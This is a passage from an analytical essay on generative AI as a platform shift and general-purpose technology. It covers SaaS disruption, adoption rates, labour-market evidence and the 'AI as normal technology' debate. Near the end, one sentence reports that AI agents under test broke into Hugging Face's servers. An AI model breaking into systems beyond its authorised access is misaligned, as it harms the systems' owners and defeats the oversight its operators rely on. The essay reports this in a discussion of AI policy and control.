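In 2025 Thompson saw a similar risk for Apple and Amazon. Apple expected language models to become a commodity that people would use on their iPhones, while Amazon expected them to be another cloud service that companies buy, like storage. He wrote that both expectations were plausible, but that each happened to suit the company's existing business. He also imagined that, if he had analysed smartphones in 2007, he might have predicted that Nokia and Microsoft would be fine and that Google was in danger because it depended on people clicking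 links on a big screen. In *The iPhone Duo, The Intelligent Personal Hub, Apple Watch Audio Intelligence*, Thompson (2026) suggested that Apple's biggest blind spot might be its belief that apps matter most.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has often compared AI with the moves to client-server, the web and the cloud that he has seen since joining the company in 1992. Lately he has sounded less sure that AI will turn out the same way. In *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?*, the technology writer John Battelle (2026) quotes a June 2026 essay in which Nadella worries about companies in every sector "ceding value to a few models that eat everything they see". According to a saying attributed to Bill Gates, something is a platform only if the companies using it together earn more from it than its owner does. A model that took most of the profit from every industry would fail this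 test.

Battelle points out that Nadella has a stake in this. Nadella's remedy is for companies to build AI systems that learn from their own staff and don't depend on any one model, and Microsoft would sell them the means to do it. Microsoft had announced its own models for businesses a week earlier. This is the kind of contest Bresnahan and Greenstein described, and Microsoft is now worried about ending up like IBM.

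### Capital spending

Investment has moved to the new layer. Evans reported in May 2026 that Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Amazon planned about $700 billion of capital spending for the year, up from roughly $400 billion in 2025. Telecoms companies worldwide spend around $300 billion a year, and oil and gas companies around $1 trillion. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was $115.8 billion, 103% higher than a year earlier, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 was the largest on record.

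The scale is unusual for software. Microsoft could write Windows once and copy it for almost nothing, but a language model uses computing power every time it answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked about selling intelligence on a meter, like electricity or water. Evans notes that the big technology companies used to need few physical assets and paid for their investments out of cash flow, and that this is no longer true.

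Still, some earlier platforms were expensive too. IBM spent heavily on the System/360, and cloud computing has needed costly data centres from the start. The spending on generative AI is good evidence that it is bigger than most earlier shifts, at least as an investment, but we can infer little from it about whether investors will get their money back or whether AI differs in kind.

### Network effects and the value of a model

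Generative AI fits the pattern of earlier platform shifts worst on network effects. Evans sees none in language models so far. A person who asks a chatbot to rewrite a letter gains nothing from the millions of others who use the same model, and can switch to a competitor the next day. Evans also finds the leading models very similar for most general uses, which makes them look like commodities.

Evans compares the companies that train models to mobile network operators. Mobile data traffic has grown enormously since 2010, and operators built the networks that carry it, but other companies made the apps and took most of the profit. If the same happens with AI models, the gatekeepers will be the firms that turn them into useful products. Evans calls this a provisional thesis. It depends on the companies that train models being unable to build all those products themselves, but Anthropic and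 OpenAI already sell agents directly to businesses.

ChatGPT's large lead over other chatbots in 2025 is a problem for the commodity view, as Evans acknowledges, because its users stayed when they could have switched. Habit and a famous name may explain why they stayed. An agent that had learned a company's procedures and held its records would be harder to replace than a chatbot, even without a network effect.

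### Incumbents that moved early

In a typical platform shift, established companies react too late, but this time several were among the first. Google reached more people more quickly than any start-up could have. It put a chatbot called AI Mode into its search engine in 2026, and more than a billion people were using it within four months, according to Battelle in *The Web As Platform*.

That may not be enough to protect the old business. In late October, Google's shares fell by more than 12% in a day, losing nearly half a trillion dollars in market value, and Battelle took this as a sign that investors finally had proof that AI answers were weakening traditional search. Google could therefore win most of the new layer's users and earn less from each. IBM defined the PC market and then lost it, which also suggests caution about early movers.

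### A technology with no known ceiling

In his 2025 presentation, Evans says one difference between this shift and earlier ones is that nobody knows how much better language models could get. With PCs, the web and smartphones, people knew the physical limits of what could happen in the next year. In 2008 a phone maker might wonder how much faster the next iPhone would be, but not whether it could do legal work. Evans quotes contrasting statements about AI from leading figures at Google. Sergey Brin said the race was on to reach artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do the full range of human mental work, while Demis Hassabis said that reaching it would need several more breakthroughs.

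One slide puts a question mark after generative AI and includes the question of whether it is another platform shift or something more. In the podcast interview *AI Eats the World*, Evans and Torenberg (2025) discuss whether it is closer to electricity or to computing itself. The May 2026 edition of the slides no longer includes the one on physical limits, and its response to the claim that everything is different this time is "it's always different".

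Not knowing the limits of generative AI weakens the argument from history more than Evans allows. Earlier platforms are a better guide to a technology that improves within limits people roughly understand than to one whose limits nobody can state. Even so, those limits could be close, and models could level off next year.

### Software as a service in 2026

Business software was the first real test of the theory. SaaS companies had made a lot of money from steady subscriptions, paid by customers who found it hard to leave. By early 2026, coding agents could write a working program from a plain-English description, and investors began to ask why customers would keep paying for those subscriptions.

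*SaaS As We Know It Is Dead*, by Forrester, a consultancy that advises software buyers, lists several fears. One is that start-ups will use AI to copy the features of complicated products. Another is that customers will get their agents from someone else. A third concerns charging for each employee with a login. A company that pays $100 a month for each of 1,000 staff spends $1.2 million a year. If agents let 600 people do the same work, the bill falls to $720,000, even though the company hasn't replaced the software.

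Tech Brew's *Is it really the end of SaaS as we know it?* (2026) reports that investors started selling software shares in late January, and that a trader called the sell-off the "SaaS-pocalypse". An index of North American software shares had its worst month since October 2008, according to the blog post *I Stopped Opening My Task App* (2026). Then Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, and in the first week of February software companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, by Forrester's count. By early March, Salesforce's shares had fallen 40% in twelve months.

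By late November software shares had rebounded. Selland (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It’s Not Wrong*, thinks the fear was just premature. Selland expects personal productivity software to go first, because one person can decide to drop it, and large systems such as Salesforce and Workday to lose one workflow at a time. Bresnahan and Greenstein's challengers took much the same route. Andrew Wilkinson, whose company Tiny has spent years buying software firms, was gloomier. According to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*科技投資人示警：AI吞噬，SaaS黃金時代將終結*, 2026), he wrote on 30 November that the traditional software business model might have reached its end.

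Share prices reflect what investors expect software companies to earn. There is less evidence on whether customers have actually left. *I Stopped Opening My Task App* cites a late-2025 survey by Retool in which 35% of companies had replaced at least one SaaS tool with something they built. Retool sells tools for building internal software, so it benefits from that finding. Evans puts the typical large American company at 400 to 500 applications, so replacing one would be a small change. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, can see what businesses pay for. He called the story overblown in *Why AI Isn’t Killing SaaS Yet* (Farley, Wiethe and Kharazian, 2026), a discussion published by an investment firm with stakes in software.

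Small tools are certainly easy to replace. The Pragmatic Engineer's *I replaced a $120/year micro-SaaS in 20 minutes with LLM-generated code* describes replacing one that handled customer testimonials on a website. Its writer, who had previously doubted the idea, thinks Workday, which handles payroll and staff records, would be harder to replace because its customers also pay for someone to keep up with each country's rules on holiday pay and payslips.

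It is less clear whether companies save money by building larger systems themselves. TechTalks' *Why AI won't kill SaaS* (2026) gives an example in which a company pays two experienced engineers $320,000 a year and spends $60,000 on hosting and AI use, a total of $380,000. The company saves money if vendors would charge more than that, but it then depends on two people. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, also warns that firms could be left with large amounts of AI-written code that nobody understands.

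Evans (2026), in *AI, tools and transformation*, gives a more basic reason to doubt that customers will become software makers. A good divorce lawyer thinks about clients all day, not about software that might help with them. Many tasks worth automating also involve hundreds of people in several departments, and no single employee can change how they all work. Companies improvise with spreadsheets and email until a task becomes regular and risky, then buy software that comes with security, maintenance and someone to hold responsible. Evans points out that Carta, a company worth $4 billion, manages what is essentially one spreadsheet for a finance director, though anyone could have made that spreadsheet before AI.

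The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a related argument about programming. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote from July, he divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering the software, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work before AI. If AI made that third ten times faster and changed nothing else, a project would still take 70% as long as before. Instant coding would only reduce that to 67%.

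This argument is weakest in assuming that AI does not affect the other two thirds, since agents can also write tests and draft specifications. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has described one or two people building in a week what used to take dozens of people months, a far larger saving than a third. Such cases may be unusual, or they may be projects where deciding and delivering were easy.

Narayanan accepts that the idea behind the February 2026 sell-off could prove right. He speculates that if agents learn to write very large programs without serious bugs, companies might make software tailored to each team, and the world might hardly need software companies. But he expects reorganisation on that scale to take decades and thinks it has barely begun, so on this view investors were wrong mainly about the timing.

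An ordinary platform shift could explain most of what has happened so far. In March, Fortune (2026) drew a comparison with printing, where competition increased as print shops multiplied, margins thinned and shops eventually merged. Evans recalls that the move to SaaS killed many software companies that could not adapt, and considers this the real reason to worry. Salesforce might lose to a newer vendor, as older firms once lost to Salesforce. Generative AI would differ more from earlier shifts if customers no longer needed a vendor, or no longer needed the software because an agent did the work.

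### Agents that do the work themselves

The main objection to calling generative AI a platform shift is that AI agents might do the work that people now do with software. A platform such as Windows runs the software an employee uses to write a report. An agent might write the report, send it and deal with the replies, and the company would then be buying the work itself.

Thompson treats AI as one more paradigm shift, but he takes seriously the possibility that it is different in kind. He describes computing up to the smartphone as a single movement, from a terminal in another room to a phone in every pocket, and thinks agents may come after that movement has ended. Agents would also change what companies are willing to pay, because a business would compare an agent's price with a salary rather than with the price of a rival program. Thompson concludes that performance would then matter more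 than cost, which would hurt Amazon, whose strength is keeping costs down.

Software companies reply that most work will still involve both people and agents. They told Fortune (2026) in February that both would use the same systems, and that the existing vendors already hold the data and control who may see it. This argument serves their interests, but it could remain true for years.

Evans's broader answer is that machines have always taken over workers' tasks. A US congressional committee held hearings on automation in 1955. Otis had launched its Autotronic automatic lift in 1950, and buttons eventually replaced lift attendants. More often, he says, the job changes. Accountants adopted adding machines, mainframes and spreadsheets, and the United States still has a great many accountants. Supermarkets that automated their stock records after barcodes arrived in 1974 ended up selling about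 five times as many products. Evans told Farnam Street that he expected people to be calling generative AI "just software" in ten years.

Evans is right that replacing a worker's task is not new. State Farm's computer was paying simple claims without a claims representative in 1962. But his examples are all machines designed for one kind of work, and the Autotronic could run lifts but not do accounts. Evans says that older software automated whatever people could describe in logical steps, and that AI extends this to anything with enough training data or results that can be checked on a large scale. If the same agent can also learn an office worker's next job, theahura's worry that people will have no other tasks to move into becomes harder to dismiss.

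Evans does not claim to know how this will turn out. Outsourced office work, such as call centres, employs about two million people in the Philippines and accounts for 8% of the country's economy. He leaves open whether their work is a job or only a task.

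## How fast generative AI has spread, compared with the PC and the internet

A platform shift mainly affects the computer industry and its customers. Economists use a broader category, the general-purpose technology, which spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. If generative AI belongs in this category, the history of electricity and computers gives some idea of how long its effects should take to appear.

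### Three marks of a general-purpose technology

Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg had already set out these three marks in "General Purpose Technologies: Engines of Growth?" (1995). The most important in their theory is that the technology leads to further inventions. Better electric motors made it worth inventing the washing machine, and sales of washing machines then gave motor makers a reason to improve their motors. Neither side collects all the benefit it creates for the other, so both tend to invest too little.

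Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, conclude that AI qualifies. As evidence of breadth, they cite an estimate that large language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%. Actual use is less even. Gallup found in August 2026 that 44% of employees in technology used AI daily, as did 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, compared with 8% to 17% in the other seven industries it tracks.

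Generative AI has clearly improved. In 2019, GPT-2's text became incoherent after a few paragraphs, and in 2025 agents were writing working programs. There is less evidence that it has led to further inventions. Esposito and Zhang cite two 2026 studies which found that the number of new firms rose by 10% to 20% in the industries where AI helps most with starting a business. These firms may not have invented anything, but a general-purpose technology should encourage people to start them.

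Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, lists the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet as earlier members of the category. If generative AI belongs in that category, it is a bigger change than, say, the move to SaaS, but that would not make it different in kind from the computer, which has the same three features.

### Why the gains arrive late

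In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained the delay. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply half until about 1920.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, which drove the machines through belts. Owners built several storeys high and packed the machines close together to keep the shafts short. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up cheaper single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order the work required, and stop one without stopping the rest. But few owners would tear down a steam factory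 that still made money, so many waited until they needed a new building anyway. David calculated that the spread of these motors could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021) how such a delay can look like a decline. Suppose an insurer takes five of its 100 claims staff off claims for a year to reorganise the work around AI. The other 95 settle 5% fewer claims, so measured output per employee falls by 5%. The five have produced a better way of working, but national statistics mostly don't count that as output. If the full staff later settles 15% more claims than before, the statistics record a sudden improvement but not the earlier investment that made it possible. Measured productivity dips and then climbs, tracing a J on a graph. The three economists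 estimated that counting the hidden investment that accompanied computers would put American productivity in 2017 about 16% above the official level.

A technology that will never pay off also begins with spending and no gains, so this theory needs evidence that companies are reorganising. There is some from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Where the employer had done nothing about chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% did so daily. Where the employer encouraged chatbot use, supplied a chatbot and trained the staff, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. Among users at workplaces with some such initiative, 17% reported entirely new tasks, such as checking a chatbot's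 output, compared with 8% of users at other workplaces. This fits David's account, although employers may have made the most effort where chatbots were already most useful.

### Counting from a common starting point

Esposito and Zhang compare how fast several technologies spread by counting years from the first usable product. They start from the first mass-market PCs in 1977, the commercial internet in 1995 and GPT-2 in February 2019. They also mark when a mass product later arrived, such as the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in November 2022. The table shows the share of employed American adults who used each technology at work, with the technology's age by both counts.

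| Technology and survey date | Share using it at work | Years since first usable product | Years since mass product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, 1984 | 25% | 7 | 3 |
| Computer, 1989 | 37% | 12 | 8 |
| Computer, 1993 | 46% | 16 | 12 |
| Internet, 1997 | 16% | 2 to 3 | – |
| Internet, 2001 | 42% | 6 | – |
| Generative AI, mid-2024 | 33% | 5 | under 2 |
| Generative AI, second quarter of 2026 | 45% | 7 | 3½ |

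Generative AI reached 45% adoption seven years after its first usable product. By the same measure, the PC took about sixteen years, and the internet reached 42% in six. Generative AI spread a little over twice as fast as the PC and about as fast as the internet. Esposito and Zhang call this pace fast but not without precedent.

GPT-2 is an odd starting point, however. Almost nobody had a use for it at work in 2019, and OpenAI withheld the full version for most of that year, whereas the Apple II of 1977 was a product people could buy and use. If the count starts at ChatGPT, generative AI reached 45% in three and a half years. The internet was at 16% after two or three years and 26% after five, so generative AI is well ahead of where the internet was at the same stage.

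The comparison with the PC changes less if the start dates for both technologies shift. ChatGPT was a mass product from the start, so its natural counterpart is the IBM PC. Computers took twelve years from the IBM PC's release in 1981 to reach 46%, so generative AI spread more than three times as fast.

Mixing the two kinds of date can make the gap between generative AI and the PC look small or large. Counting from GPT-2 and the IBM PC gives 45% after seven years for AI, against 37% after eight for the PC. Counting from ChatGPT and the Apple II gives 45% after three and a half years, against 25% after seven. The internet's start date is also debatable, and counting from the public release of the web in 1991 would put its 42% at ten years. Generative AI has spread faster at work than the PC did by any of these counts, but whether it has also spread faster than the internet depends on the date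 chosen.

The PC probably spread even more slowly than these figures suggest, because the Census Bureau asked about using a computer, and a terminal connected to a larger machine would count. In State Farm's claims system, terminals outnumbered PCs by almost seven to one in 1989. Generative AI was also easier to start using. An office that wanted PCs in 1981 had to buy them at $1,565 each, whereas a worker could try ChatGPT in a browser on a machine the employer already owned. Generative AI spread quickly partly because the earlier transitions had put computers and internet access in place, and that part of its speed is poor evidence that it differs from those transitions in any other way.

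### Occasional and daily use

The 45% includes people who use generative AI only now and then, but Gallup also measures how often employees use AI at work. In August 2026, 53% of American employees used it at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) gives the February figures as 50%, 28% and 13%. Daily use doubled from 8% in mid-2025 to 16% in August 2026.

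The comparison with the PC may reverse if we count only daily use. A clerk with a terminal in 1984 probably used it most days. If most of the 25% who used computers that year did so daily, computers were ahead of where generative AI is now, whether we count from the first usable products or from the mass-market ones. This comparison is uncertain because some jobs were done entirely on a computer, while a chatbot may do a good deal in one short session.

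The time AI saves is spread very unevenly. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. A third of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Only 9% said it saved them eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. These are people's own estimates, and few people keep records of how long their work takes without AI.

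Many users also describe AI as a useful tool rather than a new way of working. In a May 2026 Gallup survey of employees whose organisations had introduced AI, 65% said it had made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users mostly report spending less time on searching and writing, with no change in collaboration or mental effort.

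### Workers and firms

AI adoption rates are much lower for firms than for workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI in some form.

Part of the explanation is that most firms are small, but most people work for large ones. In the United States, 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees, but together they account for only 27% of employees. If an economy had 99 shops with five staff each and one insurer with 1,000, and only the insurer used AI, 1% of firms would have adopted it, but two thirds of the workforce would work for a firm that had.

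This difference seems to explain less of the gap between the two surveys of firms than Allen thinks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the Bureau's own survey by employment for almost the same months and got 32%, still far below 78%. The rest of the gap must come from who answers and how they interpret the question. The 78% comes from a survey of senior executives, who may feel some pressure to say their company uses AI, while the Census Bureau's respondents may leave out trivial uses.

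Measured AI use among businesses depends on how the survey question is worded. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and the share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025. In November 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, and the share was 17%. By October 2026 it was 24%. Part of the increase from 3.7% to 24% is therefore due to the change of question.

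Use within firms is often narrow, too. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of businesses using AI around the end of 2025 used it in three or fewer functions, such as sales. Esposito and Zhang observe that the 24% is close to the share of workers using computers seven years after the first PCs, but the resemblance means little because one is a share of firms and the other a share of workers.

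### Occupations since ChatGPT

If generative AI affects work in similar ways to the PC, its faster spread should disrupt work faster. The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, tested this by looking at the mix of occupations. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, written by members of the research team and published by Brookings, explains that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs most at risk.

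The Yale Budget Lab's dissimilarity index measures the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the mix of occupations at the starting date. If a town has 50 clerks and 50 nurses, and later has 45 clerks and 55 nurses, the index is 5%. In the United States, the index rose by about 7 points in the six years from 1996, as the internet spread. Nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, it was about one point higher than at the same stage of the internet era, according to the marketing firm Stan Ventures. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that the difference was not large and had begun before AI was widely used at work.

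In mid-2026, the Lab still found AI's effect on employment modest and the turnover of occupations similar to that of the computer and internet eras, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse of office work, but AI could still have an effect like that of computers. Clerical and administrative jobs declined for decades as computers spread, and little of that decline would have been visible after four years. The index also misses changes within an occupation, so a claims clerk who now spends the day checking an agent's decisions is still counted as a claims clerk.

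### Chatbot users in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official Danish records of pay and hours. They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after chatbots arrived, a design economists call difference-in-differences. If pay rose by 6% in both groups over that time, the estimated effect of chatbots on pay would be zero.

The estimated effects on earnings, hours and wages were close to zero. They rule out an average effect larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release, even for daily users and people who reported large gains. An earlier version, *Large Language Models* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the average time saving at 3%, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour Danish work week. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other work tasks.

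Chatbot users were more likely than others to have moved to a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. This group was too small to affect the average. Ambitious people may also be quicker both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

The Danish records end in December 2024, before coding agents came into wide use. Comparing users with non-users would also miss any effect common to both groups. If every employer became reluctant to hire journalists, for example, journalists would be hurt whether or not they used a chatbot.

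### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of an effect is among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll provider, covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers the exposed groups had at the start, they had 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had grown as fast as the other groups. That gap was 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among older workers, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

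Employers mostly did this by hiring fewer young people, and departures from exposed jobs did not rise. Employment fell most in jobs where people mainly use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work. An interest-rate rise or the end of remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the employment gap between exposed and unexposed occupations. The two groups were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Education is a bigger problem. In a version of the sample that goes back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for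 the share of graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points and left it only marginally significant. This could be due to a general slump in demand for graduates, or to AI itself, if it is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes in exposed occupations, but it was no worse at firms that had adopted chatbots. This is evidence against AI as the cause, at least up to the end of 2024. It isn't decisive, because even an employer that doesn't use AI can put off hiring a junior because of what it expects AI to do next year.

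Data on American graduates give the worry some support. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), another Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects fell by 5 percentage points at the start of their careers, and their earnings fell by 13%. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

Layoffs are a weaker indicator. American companies had attributed 208,000 job cuts to AI since May 2023, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis reported by Wilkins (2026) in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Companies may also prefer to blame AI rather than poor sales. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares the same number with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres,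 though few graduates who can't find work in marketing will take those jobs.

### Slow diffusion or no effect

Most of these findings are consistent both with AI having large effects that arrive slowly and with it having no effect on employment. Esposito and Zhang show this with an economic model in which computing becomes 50% more efficient for AI and starting a new project becomes easier. If the efficiency gain comes all at once and existing businesses need time to expand, paid hours fall by 4.6% immediately. If it spreads over seven years, they never fall by more than 0.23%. In a country with about 160 million payroll jobs, a 0.23% fall is equivalent to about 370,000 jobs, which would be hard to detect among the other changes in employment over several years.

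They then looked at payrolls in 72 American industries up to early 2026. Industries more exposed to language models did not lose significantly more jobs at existing workplaces, nor did they add more at new ones. That rules out the sudden version of their model, but it is consistent with both the slow version and no effect. The same is true of the Yale index.

The Danish result is harder to explain by slow adoption, because the people studied already used chatbots, some of them every day. If a large effect is coming, it must depend on something else, such as the reorganisation of workplaces that David described or more capable AI. The shortfall of young workers, by contrast, suggests that AI has already had an effect, unless something else caused the shortfall. The most likely alternative is the demand for graduates.

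Productivity figures are equally hard to interpret. If 45% of workers saved 3% of their time and were as productive in that time as in the rest of the week, total output would rise by about 1.4%. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, that is roughly 0.4% a year, which normal fluctuations in productivity growth could easily hide. But in a few industries that use AI heavily, output per worker is rising fast while payrolls shrink, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026).

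Payroll statistics can also mislead in the other direction, because they record job losses quickly and new kinds of work late. Between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, American firms in their first year added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while older firms had a net loss of almost a million. Data on the older firms alone would have shown employment falling, even though it was rising overall.

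Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, thinks AI is in the first five years of a fifty-year diffusion and has barely touched family life, food or transport. If he is right, the PC is a reasonable guide to the pace, and some people find this reassuring because slow diffusion would leave more time to keep AI under control. But the effects could still arrive unevenly. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. If that pattern holds, stable employment before a recession would be a poor predictor of employment during one.

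## The argument that AI is a normal technology

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, meaning one whose effects, however large, come through slow diffusion and stay under human control. Electricity and the internet are also normal by this definition. Their theory of AI's future rests on the idea that if AI takes decades to spread, people may have decades to adapt to it and learn to control it.

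### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe today's AI as a tool and argue that thinking of it as a humanlike mind doesn't help anyone understand its effects on society. They predict that the large economic and social effects will take decades, which they regard as the median outcome, though they give no probabilities. They also argue that people should stay in control of AI, which in their view requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs.

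The thesis that AI is a normal technology contains both a prediction and a prescription, which are hard to separate. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, reduces most of the thesis to the prediction that there is no quick route to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies, and the choice to keep people supervising AI even when it is tempting to let it run alone. This makes the thesis hard to refute, because if an unsupervised system caused a disaster, defenders of the thesis could reply that people had ignored the advice.

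The word "normal" has also caused confusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that their title would ideally have been "AI as Technology". They want people to treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, and did not mean that AI was mundane or predictable, or that technologies divide into normal and abnormal ones. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, objects that a change can come slowly and still differ in kind from every earlier one. That is true, and compatible with the thesis, which mostly concerns how fast AI will change society and how dangerous it is.

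A "normal" future could still be very strange. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discussed companies whose chief executives have to follow an AI's advice because every competitor does. Narayanan thought the world was definitely heading that way, over decades, and compared it to how companies today can't compete without the internet. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* replies that such systems would be nothing like the internet.

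This is a good objection, because the internet doesn't decide what a company should do. An executive who can't risk overruling a machine controls the company only formally. Narayanan answers that jobs will keep shifting towards whatever AI cannot yet do, and that it is too early to reason about companies that AI runs entirely.

### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages between a new AI method and its full effect on society. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, illustrates them with a legal research tool. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank list what slows each stage. The table combines that list with Jotwell's example and adds detail to the example.

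| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A developer trains a better language model | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | A company builds a legal research tool on the model | Products need reliability, and feedback from real use |
| Adoption | Some lawyers start using the tool | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be costly |
| Diffusion | Most firms use it and reorganise their work around it | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

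The limit on invention is the least convincing. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and they cite a study of more than a billion citations which found that new ideas are less likely to become influential in fields that publish more papers. But researchers can improve a popular idea very quickly, and large language models have improved a great deal while keeping the same basic design.

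The limits on innovation are stronger. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions. A model may also be able to do a task, but not reliably. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

Some of the remaining errors appear only in use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because companies could not safely add many cars in each round.

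Adoption and diffusion depend on people outside the AI industry. A lawyer has to learn when to trust the tool, and the firm has to decide who checks its work. As with factory electrification, the largest gains may come only after a reorganisation that few firms want to begin. Some institutions barely change even when the harm from delay is obvious. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century.

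The argument built on these stages has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI affects society when people put it to use, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. Safety requirements, organisations and laws slow its use.
3. These limits lie outside the AI system, so better AI does not remove them.
4. Therefore the effects will come slowly enough for people to adapt and stay in control.

### Effects that begin inside the laboratory

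Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that AI's effects come through its use. This seems almost too obvious to state, since a model that nobody uses can't replace a worker or help a patient, and they admit that many readers find their whole thesis close to a tautology. They conclude that if benefits and harms both arise in use, governments and companies have many chances to shape them and can worry less about how fast laboratories improve their models.

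Cotra, an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy when she debated Narayanan, worries that AI companies might use their models mainly to build better models, and put only enough effort into products to keep investors interested. The public would see little change for several years and then a great deal at once. The change would still come from using AI, but the user would be the company that made the model, so it would avoid most of the slow steps between a laboratory and an ordinary workplace. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, the team behind the fast-moving scenario AI 2027, adds that AI laboratories face little regulation and are unusually good at using AI.

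Narayanan thought this unlikely because AI needs to learn from use in the outside world, and he expected the effects on everyone else to be gradual whatever happened inside the companies. He told Cotra he would count it as very strong evidence against his view if AI systems at these companies were rapidly gaining authority over broad areas of work, leading teams and moving large sums of money. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code by 2026, but writing code involves far less authority than controlling a budget.

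Development can also affect outsiders directly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers were being tested, and no customer had used them yet. A policy that focuses on how customers use AI would not have covered the break-in.

### Instant access and slow habits

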